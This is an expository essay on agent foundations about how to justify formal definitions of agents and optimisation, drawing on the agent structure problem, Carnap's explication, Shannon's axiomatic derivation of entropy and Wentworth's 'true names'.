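# How to justify formal definitions in agent foundations: axioms and the alternatives

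## What formal definitions are for in the study of agents

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety, try to define agents mathematically and prove theorems about them. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair compares this aim with two earlier successes. Newton's *Principia* let people answer questions about the motion of physical objects. The Church–Turing thesis let them understand what computing can and cannot do, by holding that a simple idealised machine can carry out exactly the procedures that a person can carry out by following fixed rules. A comparable theory of agents would help people work out what powerful AI systems may do and how to build them safely.

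Nobody has such a theory yet. The forum essay *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* describes "agent" as a slippery concept that is useful in informal talk but has no commonly accepted formal definition. *Our research agenda*, by the research group Dovetail, treats the search for definitions as part of the research problem. It says the field has no settled paradigm, so its open problems lack clear criteria of success, and researchers have to find definitions that others will accept as capturing the properties that matter.

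### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent structure?

One problem shows especially well how much depends on definitions. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant raised it in a short post in 2019. Suppose an observer sees only a system's behaviour. The system steers its environment towards a narrow set of outcomes, and it keeps doing so when the observer moves it to other environments. Can the observer conclude that the system is organised like an agent on the inside?

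In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair offers a working hypothesis that divides that organisation into three parts. A world model starts with uncertainty about which world the system is in and updates as observations arrive. A planning module finds candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. A representation of values then selects the preferred outcome, and the system takes the action predicted to lead to it. Altair reserves "agent" for things with roughly this structure and uses "policy" for anything that turns observations into actions, whether or not it is an agent.

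A thermostat is a policy that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and so steers a room into a narrow band of temperatures. Its success depends on a particular environment, because nothing in the device represents how the switch affects the room. If an electrician wires the heater backwards, the thermostat still applies the same rule and the room stays cold.

Two very different programs can play noughts and crosses without ever losing. One uses a table that lists every sequence of moves an opponent could make, with a safe reply to each. The other is a planner, which at each turn works through the possible continuations, discards the moves that lead to a loss and plays one of the rest. If both programs choose the same move whenever several are safe, no opponent can tell them apart by their moves. Yet the planner has something like a world model, a search and a goal, while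 the other program only looks up stored replies.

The two programs share a behaviour and differ in structure. *Behavior versus structure*, a short explainer, identifies behaviour with a mathematical function, meaning a set of input-output pairs. The function doesn't specify how a mechanism gets from an input to its output. For example, x + x and 2x define the same function by different operations, and quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps. Infinitely many algorithms implement any given computable function. Length and running time are properties of these algorithms, and a function has them only indirectly, through the algorithms that compute it.

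The distinction matters for safety because structure determines what a system will do on untested inputs. If someone enlarges the board, the table has no rows for the new positions, but a planner that takes the rules as an input can carry on. Even if a system has behaved like an agent in every test so far, that record alone does not settle whether it will continue to. Dovetail's members think that agents are the more dangerous kind of AI system, so they want to bound how agentic a system is from its outward behaviour. They would also welcome a negative answer, because if a system can perform reliably across many environments without being an agent, then useful systems of a less dangerous kind are possible. Altair writes that a disproof would excite him as much as a proof.

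Altair points out that for any policy that performs well, there could exist a look-up table that behaves the same way, storing one action for every possible history of observations and doing no other computation. Good behaviour therefore cannot imply agent structure without some further condition that excludes look-up tables.

He suggests two conditions that would exclude a lookup table. The first is a cap on the length of a policy's description. The number of rows in a table grows exponentially with time, so with ten possible observations at each step, a table that covers twenty steps needs more than 10^20 rows. The cap excludes the table but allows shorter programs that behave in the same way, and whatever regularity made the compression possible is then part of the shorter program's structure. The second condition is to enlarge the set of environments until the table has too few rows to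 cover them. Neither condition addresses where a table came from. Something had to work out the right entries, and for a game that is at all difficult, it may well have been a planner.

John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) set out an earlier version after Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof. In this version, a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their possible states, and the aim is to prove that it very probably contains a world model and a search process. To count as contained, the search process must be a separate subsystem that takes in a goal, returns a plan, and exchanges nothing else of substance with the rest of the system. Wentworth and Altair are plainly after the same thing but describe it differently, since Altair's three-part agent need not be divided so cleanly.

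### Why there is no conjecture yet

In Altair's formal setting, a system consists of a policy and an environment that take turns. The environment emits an observation, and the policy responds by updating its internal state and outputting an action. The environment then updates its own state in response to the action and emits the next observation. One then runs every policy in every member of an environment class, the set of possible worlds under consideration. The class must be varied, because if it contained only mazes without loops, a policy could always reach the exit by staying against the left wall, and studying that policy would teach us little about agency.

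To prove a theorem in this setting, Altair needs a measure of performance and a measure of agent structure. He gives each a type signature, which specifies a function's input and output types but not the function itself. The performance measure takes a policy and a time and returns a real number. He expects it to obey some axioms but otherwise leaves it unspecified. For instance, a policy should score lower than another if every state it brings about is worse than every state the other brings about. The measure of agent structure takes a policy and returns a number, which is highest for ideal agents and perhaps zero for look-up tables. He gives no rule for computing this number from a policy's internals.

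Altair wants to prove that a system's size, running time and performance together guarantee some minimum of agent structure. But he writes that this is "still not a conjecture" while the main terms are undefined. A conjecture has to be true or false, and a sentence with undefined words is neither. The cap on description length also depends on a missing definition. If the cap is too low, it removes every policy that performs well, so Altair sets it no lower than the length of a policy that is an agent, "whatever we mean by that".

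A proof is worth having only if there is some reason to accept its definitions. Defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent can produce makes the theorem trivial. If a world model is defined as anything inside a system that carries information about the system's surroundings, the bent metal strip in an old thermostat counts as one.

Altair thinks the proof itself might supply a reason to adopt its definition of an agent. His precedent is Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who measured the uncertainty in a probability distribution by its entropy, minus the sum of p log p over the possible outcomes. Shannon derived his definition of information from axioms (four intuitive ones, by Altair's count), which are requirements that any acceptable definition of the concept must meet. People found the derivation "a highly convincing reason to adopt that definition".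 Altair hopes for something similar with agents. If a sufficiently intuitive criterion of robust optimisation, meaning success at steering outcomes across many environments, turned out to imply one very particular agent structure, researchers would have a similarly compelling reason to adopt that definition of agent structure. Dovetail says more generally that a positive solution to the problem would be a fairly strong argument that the definition of "agent" in the proof is a natural one.

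That joins a historical claim to a hope, and both can be questioned. The axioms may not have been what persuaded people about entropy, and a theorem about agents may not be able to persuade anyone in the same way.

### What it can mean to justify a definition

A definition, unlike a theorem, is a decision about how to use a word, but some definitions are still better than others. The most detailed account of what makes them better comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used "explication" to mean replacing a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, for some purpose. *Explication Defended* (Maher 2007) points out that the definition in an explication cannot be false, because it only stipulates what the new concept is. The explication can still fail. It may treat several concepts that share a name as one, or the new concept may differ from the old one in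 ways that keep it from serving the old one's purpose.

Carnap held that before defining a word, one should explain informally which use of it is meant and give clear examples of what it does and does not apply to. He then asked for four properties in the replacement. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, illustrates them with Carnap's own example of replacing "warmer" with "temperature".

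- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one. Things that feel warmer mostly do have a higher temperature.
- Exactness: the new concept comes with explicit rules of use. In the case of temperature, thermometers supply them.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to formulate general statements, which may be empirical laws or mathematical theorems. Temperature appears in the ideal gas law.
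- Simplicity: the rules for the concept, and the laws that contain it, are simple.

All four are matters of degree, and they can conflict. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) discusses another of Carnap's examples, in which biologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish with a narrower one that excludes whales. The new concept was less similar to the old one, even in a case that had seemed perfectly clear, but it figures in more generalisations. Many commentators take Carnap to have ranked fruitfulness above the other criteria, though Pinder thinks the method itself includes no ranking and people choose one to suit their purpose. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he held that a concept has no "correct" explicatum and that different explicata can coexist for different purposes.

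P. F. Strawson, a philosopher who preferred to study concepts as people ordinarily use them, objected in 1963 that replacing a concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder argues that the objection is stronger than the phrase "changes the subject" suggests. On Strawson's view, philosophical puzzles arise from the many everyday uses of a concept, and a scientific replacement serves a narrower purpose. The replacement may therefore never give rise to the puzzle, in which case it cannot explain why the puzzling line of thought seemed sound.

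Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, and that nobody blames a bacteriologist for using a finer blade. Maher finds this inadequate, and he seems right to, because the bacteriologist isn't trying to answer a question about the pocketknife, whereas formal definitions are often used to answer questions posed in ordinary language. Maher's own defence is more modest. To find out whether an ordinary sentence is true, one can build an exact counterpart and try to prove or refute it. The attempt often reveals that the original sentence was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones in other cases, there is some reason to expect a match here. One can also translate the proof back into ordinary terms and check whether it still looks sound.

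The objection applies to agents with little change. People worry about AI agents in a loose, ordinary sense of the word. Even if a theorem about "agents" in some technical sense has a rigorous proof, its relevance to that worry depends on how well the technical sense matches the ordinary one in cases that people can already judge.

These arguments use three kinds of theorem that are easy to confuse. A uniqueness theorem shows that only one formula, up to a choice of unit, satisfies a given list of axioms; the standard example is Shannon's theorem about entropy. A representation theorem shows that anything whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as if it maximised a certain quantity. A structure theorem, sometimes called a selection theorem, lets us infer something about a system's internal organisation from how well it behaves. For Wentworth, a result that shows only that a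 system behaves as if it were an agent earns "zero credit" as a solution to his problem. Altair hopes that a structure theorem could give us a reason to adopt a definition, as Shannon's uniqueness theorem did for entropy.

People argue for a definition in five ways. They derive it from axioms, point to the theorems that follow from it, test it against examples whose status seems clear, ask whether it helps them to predict and measure things, or observe that researchers who started from different places arrived at the same concept. Most of these correspond to criteria on Carnap's list. Axioms and examples test whether a definition is similar to the concept it replaces, while theorems and predictions are two forms of fruitfulness. Agreement between independent definitions has no counterpart on the list. If a vague concept can have several adequate replacements and no correct one, it is not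 obvious why it should matter that two people chose the same replacement.

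## The case for deriving a definition from axioms

Altair uses Shannon's entropy as the example of a definition that people had compelling reasons to accept. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a source of messages as something that picks one symbol after another with known probabilities. He wanted a number, H, to measure how uncertain an observer is about a pick before seeing it. He thought it reasonable to require three things of H.

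- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in H.
- Growth: when all outcomes are equally likely, H increases with the number of outcomes. A fair die leaves an observer more uncertain than a fair coin does.
- Grouping: if someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole is the weighted sum of H for the parts, where the weight of each part is the probability that it takes place.

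Shannon illustrates the grouping rule with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A person could pick among them in one go. Alternatively, they could toss a fair coin, take the first outcome on heads, and on tails choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both procedures give the three outcomes the same probabilities, so they should carry the same total uncertainty. Because the second choice comes up only half the time, it counts half:

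H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 H(2/3, 1/3)

Shannon proved that the only functions that meet all three requirements have the form H = −K Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the outcomes and K is a positive constant that only sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and both sides of the example equal 1.459 bits. The left side is 0.5 + 0.528 + 0.431, and the right side is 1 + 1/2 × 0.918.

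*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair) credits Shannon with four axioms, but his 1948 paper has three. The number four better fits a later list by the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin. *Thermodynamic Semirings* (Marcolli and Thorngren, 2011) gives Khinchin's axioms as continuity, the grouping rule, a requirement that entropy be highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and a requirement that adding an impossible outcome leave entropy unchanged. Shannon's growth axiom is not on this list, but it follows from the last two. If a fair six-sided die is given an impossible seventh face, its entropy stays the same. The die now has seven outcomes that are not equally likely, so its entropy is no higher than that of a fair seven-sided die. *Generalized information and entropy measures in physics* (Beck, 2009) states Khinchin's list slightly differently, replacing continuity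 with a requirement that the measure depend only on the probabilities. All of these lists lead to Shannon's formula.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with the case of n equally likely outcomes, where the value of H is written A(n). Three tosses of a fair coin can pick one of eight equally likely outcomes, so the grouping rule gives A(8) = 3A(2). In general, A(s^m) = m A(s). This relates the values of A on the powers of one number, but it doesn't yet relate A(3) to A(2), because no power of 3 is also a power of 2.

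The requirement that H grow with the number of outcomes relates A(3) to A(2). Since 3^10 (59,049) lies between 2^15 (32,768) and 2^16 (65,536), 10 A(3) must lie between 15 A(2) and 16 A(2), so A(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times A(2). Using 3^100 instead narrows the range to 1.58 to 1.59. The logarithm also grows and turns powers into multiples, so log 3 / log 2 lies in the same range every time. Higher powers make the range arbitrarily narrow, so A(3) / A(2) must equal log 3 / log 2. The same argument works for any pair of numbers, so A(n) = K log n.

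Next come unequal probabilities that are fractions. Take 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 again, and imagine a fair die with three red faces, two blue faces and one green face. The uncertainty about which face comes up is K log 6. But one can also split the question and ask for the colour first and then for the face. The uncertainty about the colour is H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6), which is the unknown. The uncertainty that remains about the face is K log 3 half the time, K log 2 a third of the time, and zero if the colour is green. By the grouping rule,

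K log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K (1/2 log 3 + 1/3 log 2)

In bits, 2.585 = H + 1.126, so H is 1.459, as before. The same method works for any set of rational probabilities if the die has enough faces. If n of the N faces are a given colour, the probability of that colour is p = n/N, and rearranging the equation gives H = −K Σ p log p.

The remaining cases are irrational probabilities, such as 1/√2. Fractions can approximate these as closely as we like, and H is continuous, so its values at fractions determine its values there too.

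### The method at its best

Few people have a direct opinion on whether −p log p is the right quantity to add up, and other formulas look just as good at first. One is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws differ. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and it is simpler than Shannon's formula.

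Of the two formulas, only Shannon's satisfies the grouping rule. For probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the simpler formula gives 0.611 in one step and 0.722 in two steps with Shannon's weights. The answers would match if the second choice had a weight of a quarter instead of a half. Someone who prefers the simpler formula therefore has to explain why a choice that comes up half the time should count for only a quarter. This is a much clearer disagreement than one about which formula looks more natural.

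The main strength of deriving a definition from axioms is that people can judge simple requirements one at a time, and a critic who dislikes the result has to name the requirement he rejects. Beck, for example, has no doubt about three of Khinchin's axioms but finds the grouping rule much less obvious, and he describes other measures that physicists get by weakening it.

A uniqueness theorem also prevents someone from listing several sensible requirements and then choosing a favourite among the many formulas that meet them. Shannon's theorem, for example, leaves only the choice of unit open. Carnap held that a vague concept has no single correct replacement, and a uniqueness theorem doesn't refute him, since people may still disagree about the requirements. But they can now argue about statements whose meaning they understand.

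The formula also has properties that Shannon did not assume. H is zero only when one outcome is certain. The uncertainty about two events together is never more than the sum of their separate uncertainties, and it equals the sum only when the events are independent. Learning one thing never increases the average uncertainty about another. People expect these properties from a measure of uncertainty, and poorly chosen requirements could have produced a formula without them. Shannon took the properties as further support for H, although he put more weight on what the definition would let him prove.

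One might object that a mathematician who already wants a particular formula can look for requirements that produce it. In *Axioms in Mathematical Practice*, Schlimm (2013) argues that fewness, simplicity and self-evidence are ideals for axioms, which mathematicians give up when other considerations weigh more. He also says that axioms always originate in some existing body of knowledge. Shannon's paper fits this description, since pages before the three requirements he announces that he will use an essentially logarithmic measure throughout, as the engineer Ralph Hartley had done for equally likely messages.

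This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a reader can assess the grouping rule without knowing what Shannon hoped to get from it. However, a derivation is only as persuasive as its least natural axiom, and some derivations need an axiom that nobody would have thought of in advance. Fullwood (2021), in *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information*, proves that six axioms single out mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells an observer about another. Some are easy to accept, such as the requirements that the measure be symmetric between the two variables and that a constant carry no information about anything. Without the first, conditional entropy would also qualify, and without the second, joint entropy would.

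But one of Fullwood's axioms concerns "Markov triangles", chains of two noisy channels where the input and the final output together determine the middle value. Fullwood writes that their broader significance for information measures is still undetermined. Such an axiom can be mathematically useful and still give an outsider little reason to accept the definition.

### Other routes to the logarithm

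Mathematicians have also reached Shannon's formula from different starting points. Fullwood mentions John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster, who began with the loss of information instead of uncertainty. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, records only whether the result is odd or even, and later throws away the record. Baez, Fritz and Leinster assign a number to the loss at each such step and require it to meet three conditions. When one step follows another, the losses add. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two steps and keeps a record of the toss, the loss is the average of the two steps' losses, weighted by the coin's probabilities. Small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in the loss. These conditions imply that the loss is a constant times the fall in Shannon entropy. In the example, the first step loses 1.585 bits and the second loses 1 bit, which add up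 to the 2.585 bits of the original roll.

Marcolli and Thorngren report a stranger case, in which Shannon entropy turned up in work that wasn't meant to measure information. Alain Connes and Caterina Consani were constructing a new kind of addition for number systems in which 1 + 1 = 1, and had to choose a weighting function. They found that the addition is commutative and associative, and has zero as its identity, only if the function is a constant raised to the power of the Shannon entropy.

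Logarithms keep coming up in these derivations largely because of additivity. In *All you need is log*, Balsubramani (2026) studies measures of how different several probability distributions are. He requires that processing the data never make the distributions easier to tell apart, and that the measure add over independent experiments. Repeating an experiment n times must therefore multiply the measure by n, whereas it raises the overlap between the distributions, a number between 0 and 1, to the nth power. Balsubramani proves that a measure that depends on only one such overlap must be a constant times minus the logarithm of that overlap. If the measure may depend on more than one overlap, the requirements allow a family of measures, all built from such logarithms and their limits. He credits this more general result to earlier work.

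### The same method applied to optimisation

A similar derivation is possible for at least one part of agent-like behaviour: steering the world into a small set of preferred outcomes. Suppose someone has ranked all the possible outcomes of a task from best to worst, and a system brings about one of them. Let f be the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached. If there are a thousand outcomes and the system reaches the third best, f is 0.003. Now suppose a measure of optimisation has three properties.

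- It depends only on f.
- It falls as f grows, so that a system scores more for hitting a smaller target.
- When a system carries out two independent tasks, its score for the pair is the sum of its scores for each.

We can write the measure as g(f). For two tasks with fractions f1 and f2, the fraction of joint outcomes that are at least as good on both tasks is f1 × f2, so the third property gives g(f1 × f2) = g(f1) + g(f2). Setting both fractions to 1 shows that g(1) = 0, and applying the equation repeatedly shows that g(f^n) = n g(f). Shannon had the same relation between powers and multiples for equally likely outcomes, and the same narrowing of ranges shows that the only solution is g(f) = −K log f, with K positive.

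A system that reaches the best eighth of the outcomes in one task scores 3 bits, and a system that reaches the best thirty-second in another scores 5 bits. A system that does both has hit a target containing 1/256 of the combined outcomes, which scores 3 + 5 = 8 bits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) but did not derive it from axioms. He said he took the logarithm because the fractions are usually tiny. For example, a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters would almost certainly not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The derivation gives a better reason, which is that no other measure has the three properties.

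Deriving a measure from axioms also makes it easier to see which assumption a critic rejects. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader complained that the measure ignores how many trials a system needs. Another thought that finding the highest peak in a landscape with many hills takes more power than finding the peak in a landscape of the same size with only one, even if the two peaks are equally hard to hit at random. Both readers reject the assumption that only f matters. Yudkowsky replied to the second that he wanted to measure the size of the target, not how hard it would be for a particular kind of search to find.

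More importantly for the agent structure problem, the assumption also means that the two programs that never lose at noughts and crosses get the same score. One plans and the other only looks up replies, but they reach the same outcomes. So −K log f could serve as only one of the two measures Altair needs, the measure of performance. It meets the one requirement he suggests for that measure, since a policy with worse outcomes throughout scores lower.

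The third axiom, additivity, is a stronger assumption for tasks than for information. Shannon remarks that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and it is hard to disagree. Whether the scores for two tasks add up depends on how the preferences over them combine. Suppose each task has eight ranked outcomes and a system reaches the second best in both. It scores 2 bits on each task, so additivity gives 4 bits for the pair. This is right if a joint outcome counts as at least as good only when it is at least as good on both tasks, since 4 of the 64 joint outcomes then qualify. If the system would instead accept a worse result on one task for a better result on the other, and ranks joint outcomes by the sum of the two ranks, then best and third best is as good as second best twice. In that case 6 of the 64 qualify and the score drops to 3.4 bits. The third axiom therefore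 rules out trade-offs between tasks, which most people would expect an agent to make.

### What the axioms leave open

Accepting all three axioms is not enough to calculate a score. Yudkowsky says explicitly that his measure needs a preference order and a measure over the possible outcomes, which can be a simple count if the set of outcomes is finite.

The choice of measure can change the score a great deal, even for the same device in the same room. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees, every temperature in this band is equally good, and every other temperature is worse. If the possible outcomes run from 0 to 40 degrees and every degree counts the same, the band is a twentieth of the range and the thermostat scores 4.3 bits. If an observer records only "too cold", "right" and "too hot", and gives the three equal weight, the thermostat scores 1.6 bits. If the room would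 be in the band for only one hour in a thousand without the heating, and the observer uses that probability, the thermostat scores 10 bits.

*How to measure optimisation power* states the objection in general form. People often explain a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take a million random tries to match, but this is not rigorous until someone specifies what a random try is. Yudkowsky's answer is closest to the third way of scoring the thermostat. He uses the probabilities that the outcomes would have if there were no optimisation process. That is a sensible choice, but it requires describing what the world would be like without the system, which is easy for a heater but very hard for a government.

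The preference order raises a deeper problem, because anyone who can choose the preferences afterwards can give a high score to anything. Suppose a coin is flipped 30 times and we say that a mind wanted exactly the resulting sequence. Then f is 1 in 2^30, and the mind scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky deals with this by adding a test from outside the measure. A goal should be attributed to a system only if describing the goal and the system's power shortens the description of later observations by more than the added description's own length. Stating the desired sequence of coin flips takes about 30 bits, so attributing that goal doesn't shorten the description overall.

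Shannon's theorem also takes an input as given, namely the probabilities. But Shannon could estimate those by counting letters in English text, and he didn't intend his formula to explain where they came from. With agents, the missing input is the system's preferences, which are a large part of what researchers want to find. If they must know what a system prefers before they can measure how strongly it optimises, they can't use the measure to find out whether the system has preferences at all.

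### Published measures of intelligence and optimisation

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had to choose the same two inputs for their measure of intelligence, the best-known formal one. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed about 70 informal definitions and concluded that intelligence is broadly an ability to achieve goals in many environments. They formalised this as a weighted sum of the rewards an agent can expect in each computable environment.

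Legg and Hutter stipulate the preferences by having each environment give out rewards, which determine the agent's score. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that otherwise an agent could score well just by having a utility function with high values. The weights favour environments that a short program can generate, but the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so someone has to choose a reference machine. Hibbard proved that for any single environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's intelligence is as close as one likes to its performance in that environment alone. For example, one could choose a machine on which intelligence is almost entirely skill at chess.

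No uniqueness theorem supports the measure, and its proponents don't claim one. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as a formal version of a verbal characterisation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* defends it by arguing, for instance, that it ranks simple adaptive agents sensibly and does not depend on imitating humans. These arguments are reasonable, but they are of a different kind from Shannon's.

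The thesis *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* is closer to his method. It starts from axioms of utility and derives a version of expected-utility maximisation as a principle for how agents with limited computing resources should choose. It assumes an agent with a utility function, so it cannot be used to test whether a given system is one.

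Altair considers expected utility the most natural measure of performance for his own problem. Using it would again require a utility function over states and a probability for each environment. He suspects an order over the states may be enough, but he does not know when such an order is enough to compare whole collections of runs.

The most direct attempt to repeat Shannon's success for optimisation has produced a negative result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviewed existing proposals, including Yudkowsky's, and found none satisfactory. Its sequel of August 2023, *Optimisation Measures*, asks whether a useful measure can be derived from utility functions or preference orders, as Shannon's was from probability distributions. It states its requirements formally and proves that no measure can meet them all, which it counts as evidence against this line of research. The three axioms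 that lead to −K log f are consistent but weak. Because f depends only on how outcomes are ranked, a system gets the same credit for moving up one place whether that saves a thousand more people or a million more. *Optimisation Measures* also presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that relaxes one of its requirements. Anyone who adopts the proposal is treating that requirement as a desideratum, a property that is good to have but not essential, and needs some other reason for giving it up and keeping the rest.

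## The case for judging a definition by the results it yields

Shannon's entropy is the usual example of a definition derived from axioms, but Shannon himself thought it was justified mainly by its results. Directly after stating his uniqueness theorem, he wrote that the theorem and its assumptions are "in no way necessary for the present theory". He had included them chiefly to make some of his later definitions plausible, and the "real justification" of those definitions would lie in their implications. The method he preferred is to adopt a definition, prove things with it, and keep it if the results are good.

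### What entropy tells an engineer

The best-known implication is the source coding theorem, which concerns how few binary digits a message needs. Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each letter is independent of the ones before it. The simplest code gives every letter two digits. But A comes up half the time, so it pays to give A a shorter codeword, even if C and D then need longer ones. Shannon's code is 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can read 0110100 only as A, C, B, A. The average length is

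1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 digits per letter

The entropy of the source is also 1.75 bits. A thousand letters take about 1,750 digits instead of 2,000.

No code of this kind can do better, because short codewords rule out others. If the codeword for A is 0, no other codeword can begin with 0, so A uses up half of all possible strings. A codeword of length k uses up a share of 1/2^k, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1, a limit called the Kraft inequality. Niven (2007), in *Combinatorial Information Theory*, uses it to recover Shannon's formula. The average length is smallest when each letter's share equals its probability, so a letter with probability p should have a codeword of length −log p, and the average length is then −Σ p log p. This derivation gets the logarithm from counting strings of digits, without assuming the grouping rule.

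Usually −log p isn't a whole number. For probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the entropy is 1.459 bits, but the best code for single letters averages 1.5 digits per letter. Encoding the letters in pairs lowers the average to 1.486, and longer blocks bring it arbitrarily close to the entropy. Shannon's general theorem covers any source with an entropy of H bits per symbol and any noiseless channel that carries C bits per second. The channel can transmit symbols at an average rate arbitrarily close to C/H per second, but never above C/H.

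An engineer with no opinion about what "uncertainty" means still wants to know how many digits she needs. For the source with four letters, the simpler rival formula based on squared probabilities gives 0.656, which is not the number of digits she needs.

Shannon defended other definitions in the same way, without giving axioms for them. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 random binary digits per second and noise flips one in every hundred. Shannon calculated the transmission rate by subtracting the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent, which is 81 bits per second, leaving 919. Counting the correct digits instead would give 990, but the same method would give 500 bits per second for a channel whose output had nothing to do with its input, because half the digits would still be right by chance. To support his definition, Shannon imagined an observer who sees both ends of the channel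 and sends corrections to the receiver over a second channel. He proved that the smallest capacity the second channel needs to correct the errors is 81 bits per second.

Shannon then defined the capacity of a noisy channel as the highest rate that any source can achieve after this subtraction. He proved that suitable codes can transmit at rates up to the capacity with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can do so at a higher rate. He called these results "the main justification" for the definition.

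### How others judged the axioms

Altair's claim that people found the axioms highly convincing does not fit well with some of the later history. Lad, Sanfilippo and Agrò (2015), in *Extropy*, report the views of several prominent users of entropy. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who built a general method of inference on entropy, took the derivation more seriously than Shannon had. But he found the grouping rule not "quite so intuitively compelling" as the other axioms and hoped someone would find a better argument for it. Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas begin their textbook with the definitions and trust in their "later utility". Another physicist, Ariel Caticha, writes that entropy's formal properties can fully justify its use after the fact.

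The information theorist Imre Csiszár reviewed sixty years of deriving information measures from axioms in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008). He concluded that calling a quantity a measure of information is justified by theorems that show its "operational significance", meaning that it is the answer to a question about some task. He knew of one case in which axioms had led to a new measure of practical interest, and another in which they had started research that later found uses for a measure. He also valued proofs that no measure with certain desirable properties exists. But he thought that the main axiomatic results of the previous thirty years interested mostly specialists in functional equations.

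That is little for a large literature to have produced. Csiszár was more favourable to axioms for rules of inference, which specify how to choose a probability distribution when the evidence is consistent with several. These axioms concern a task, so a measure that emerges from them already has a use.

### Definitions that change with their proofs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) that mathematicians often work on a definition and a theorem together, instead of settling the definition first. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0.

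Lakatos preferred to look at where the proof fails for these cases. Declaring that they are not "really" polyhedra would protect the formula without explaining anything. The proof he discusses removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is possible for a cube but not for a picture frame or a hollow cube. This suggests a new concept, the polyhedron whose surface can be flattened in this way. The theorem holds for such polyhedra, with a further condition on the faces that another counterexample makes necessary. Nobody would have listed this property among the intuitive features of a polyhedron, but the proof gave a reason to care about it.

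Jamie Tappenden, another philosopher of mathematics, uses prime numbers as an example in his work on why some definitions prove more fruitful than others. At school, a prime is a number greater than 1 that has no factors except 1 and itself. Algebraists instead require that if a prime divides a product, it must divide one of the numbers multiplied. The two definitions agree for ordinary whole numbers, but they differ for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 has no proper factors, but it divides the second product without dividing either of the numbers multiplied. Mathematicians gave the name "prime" to the algebraists' concept because the important theorems about factorisation depend on it, even though the school definition is closer to what most people mean by a prime.

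Two definitions of an agent could easily split in a similar way, agreeing about every system examined so far but differing about systems nobody has built. The theorems each definition supports would then be one of the few grounds for choosing between them.

### "True names"

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) is the clearest statement of this approach in agent foundations. He starts from Goodhart's law, that a stand-in for a goal stops being a good stand-in once people or machines optimise for it. In his example, a Soviet nail factory makes tiny, useless nails when planners reward it for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when they reward total weight instead. He uses "true name" for a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended even under a lot of optimisation.

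His example of a true name is mutual information. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the leaked signal and the signals inside. An adversary may still learn something. If the internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device emits a pulse whenever the signal is not 0, the correlation is exactly zero, because 1 and −1 produce the same pulse. But a listener can tell whether the signal is 0, and so learns 0.918 of the signal's 1.585 bits.

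If the mutual information is zero, the leak and the internal signal are independent. Observing the leak then doesn't change the probabilities of the internal signal, so no calculation on the leak can reveal anything about it. This short proof covers every attack that uses only the leak, including ones nobody has thought of.

For Wentworth, the "real acid test" of a true name is to prove, mathematically and empirically, that systems which meet the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. He wants true names for concepts such as optimisation, goals, world models and abstraction. With a true name for goals, researchers could inspect a trained AI system directly for goals that its developers did not intend. A looser definition might work at first and then fail, because training that penalised systems for matching it could produce systems with unintended goals that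 the definition misses.

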